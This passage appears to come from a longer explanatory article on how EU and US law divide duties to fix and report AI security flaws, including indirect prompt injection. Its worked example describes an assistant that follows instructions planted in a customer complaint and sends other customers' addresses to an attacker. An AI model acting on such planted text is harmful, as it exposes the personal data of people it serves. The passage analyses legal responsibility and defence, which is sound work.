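Article 12 does not let the coordinator impose that date, make a company reply or write a fix, or make a researcher stay silent. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country implements it through its own laws, which may give the coordinator more authority or attach conditions to legal protection for researchers. Other parts of NIS2 let supervisory authorities give binding instructions to the organisations they oversee, including larger cloud providers, but those powers concern the organisation's own security and do not let the coordinator decide who should fix a shared flaw.

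The Cyber Resilience Act gives coordinators some stronger powers after an attack. A coordinator can warn users directly and, in some cases, tell the public about a severe incident or require the manufacturer to do so. These powers don't include ordering a repair. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the act, will be responsible for products that break its security rules.

The coordinator can also withhold a manufacturer's notification from other countries' teams for a limited time, for example while the parties are coordinating disclosure. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* allows this only in exceptional circumstances and for a justified cybersecurity reason. The delay restricts what authorities send one another but does not place the researcher under an embargo, and neither law requires the researcher to report the flaw to an authority.

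### The AI Act and the ETSI standard

The EU's AI Act divides duties along the supply chain, but mainly for *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess job applicants. The provider of such a system must make it resistant to outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change its behaviour or output. This requirement covers indirect prompt injection well. Another company can become the provider by putting its name on the system, substantially modifying it, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a firm that turned a general chatbot into a hiring tool could take on the provider's duties.

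Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and components to agree in writing on the information and help the suppliers will give, which could include help with security reports. The rule does not apply to free, open-source tools, so the volunteer author of an MCP server would not have to sign anything.

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses to as late as December 2027. The timing doesn't affect the furniture retailer, because an assistant that sorts complaints is not normally high-risk. If both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act cover a high-risk product, and it demonstrably meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, it also satisfies the AI Act's. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish more guidance on how the two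 laws fit together.

General-purpose models have their own rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Providers must give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most capable models, which the act describes as posing "systemic risk", must also keep them secure and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Longpre and colleagues cite the act's Article 73, on high-risk systems, as another early example of mandatory incident reporting. A serious incident must involve serious harm, such as a death or major property damage, so a newly discovered prompt injection would not normally qualify.

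ETSI, a European standards organisation, divides the work more directly in its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223. *Developers* create or adapt an AI model or system, while *system operators* deploy it within their own organisation. Both must publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Developers must provide security updates where possible and tell operators about them, and operators must pass the updates on to users.

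The standard also requires developers to have a plan for reducing risk when they can't provide an update, as is usually the case with prompt injection. An operator must be able to justify using a poorly documented or insecure component, so the retailer could not simply blame the volunteer whose server it had chosen.

But the standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. It doesn't specify how two developers should divide responsibility for a flaw, and one company can be both developer and operator. Following it also doesn't create a legal presumption that a product meets the Cyber Resilience Act. That would require a *harmonised standard* listed in the EU's Official Journal, and Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, found none there in September 2026.

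### What US law leaves to contract

The United States has no federal equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act, and no general federal law requires a private software company to fix every flaw it learns of, tell a component's maintainer or accept a coordinator's timetable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose security practices are unfair or whose promises are deceptive. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state also has a law on notifying people whose personal data has been exposed.

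These rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and they don't specify whether an AI platform or a plugin's developer must fix a flaw. The two have to agree by contract who investigates, who pays and how quickly each must warn the other. A customer on standard terms may have little chance to negotiate this, and a volunteer who publishes free code usually disclaims all responsibility in the licence.

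### A Belgian retailer, an American model and a volunteer's server

Suppose the furniture retailer is based in Belgium. Its staff use an AI assistant in a web browser, on a hosted platform that runs an American company's model. The retailer has connected the assistant to a volunteer's free MCP server. At 9:00 on 1 March 2027, the retailer establishes that an attacker planted instructions in a complaint and that the assistant sent the attacker other customers' names and addresses.

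The Cyber Resilience Act probably doesn't require anyone to report this attack. The retailer uses the assistant but doesn't market it, the platform and model are hosted services, and the act doesn't cover the volunteer. The retailer's clearest duty comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours, by 9:00 on 4 March, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to customers is high, it must tell them too.

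Now suppose the retailer also offers hotels an app to install, under its own name and with the volunteer's server inside, and the attacker exploits a flaw in that app. The retailer is now a manufacturer. If it has a mitigation ready on 10 March, the duties are:

| Who | What they must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer, as manufacturer | Early warning of the attack | Belgium's coordinator and ENISA | 9:00 on 2 March |
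| Retailer, as manufacturer | Fuller notification | Belgium's coordinator and ENISA | 9:00 on 4 March |
| Retailer, as manufacturer | Final report on the flaw | Belgium's coordinator and ENISA | 24 March |
| Retailer, as manufacturer | The danger and how to reduce it | Affected hotels | After becoming aware, with no fixed number of hours |
| Retailer, under the GDPR | The leak of personal data | Data protection authority | 9:00 on 4 March |
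| Hosted platform, if NIS2 covers it | An incident that is significant for its own service | National authority or CSIRT | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| American model provider, if its model poses systemic risk | A serious incident, which this leak probably isn't | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| Volunteer | Nothing | Nobody | No deadline |

If the attack also counts as a severe incident, the retailer must submit a separate final report within a month of its fuller notification, by 4 April at the latest.

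For the attack in March 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act would require the retailer to file reports but not to fix the app. If the same attack happened in March 2028, the retailer would also have to deal with the flaw and report any flaw in the bundled server to the volunteer. The volunteer could still ignore the report, and the retailer would then have to repair its own copy, replace the server or remove it.

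Even in 2028, several useful steps would remain nobody's clear duty:

- telling the model provider and the platform that their services were part of the attack, unless a contract requires it;
- deciding which of them should change its product;
- adding a particular safeguard, such as a confirmation step, to the hosted platform;
- warning other companies that use the same combination.

If a researcher had found the flaw on 1 February, before any attack, neither the researcher nor the companies that received the report would have had to notify an authority. The retailer could not have used its own reporting deadlines to delay the researcher's article. The researcher would still have decided when to publish, unless they had agreed to wait or national law required otherwise.
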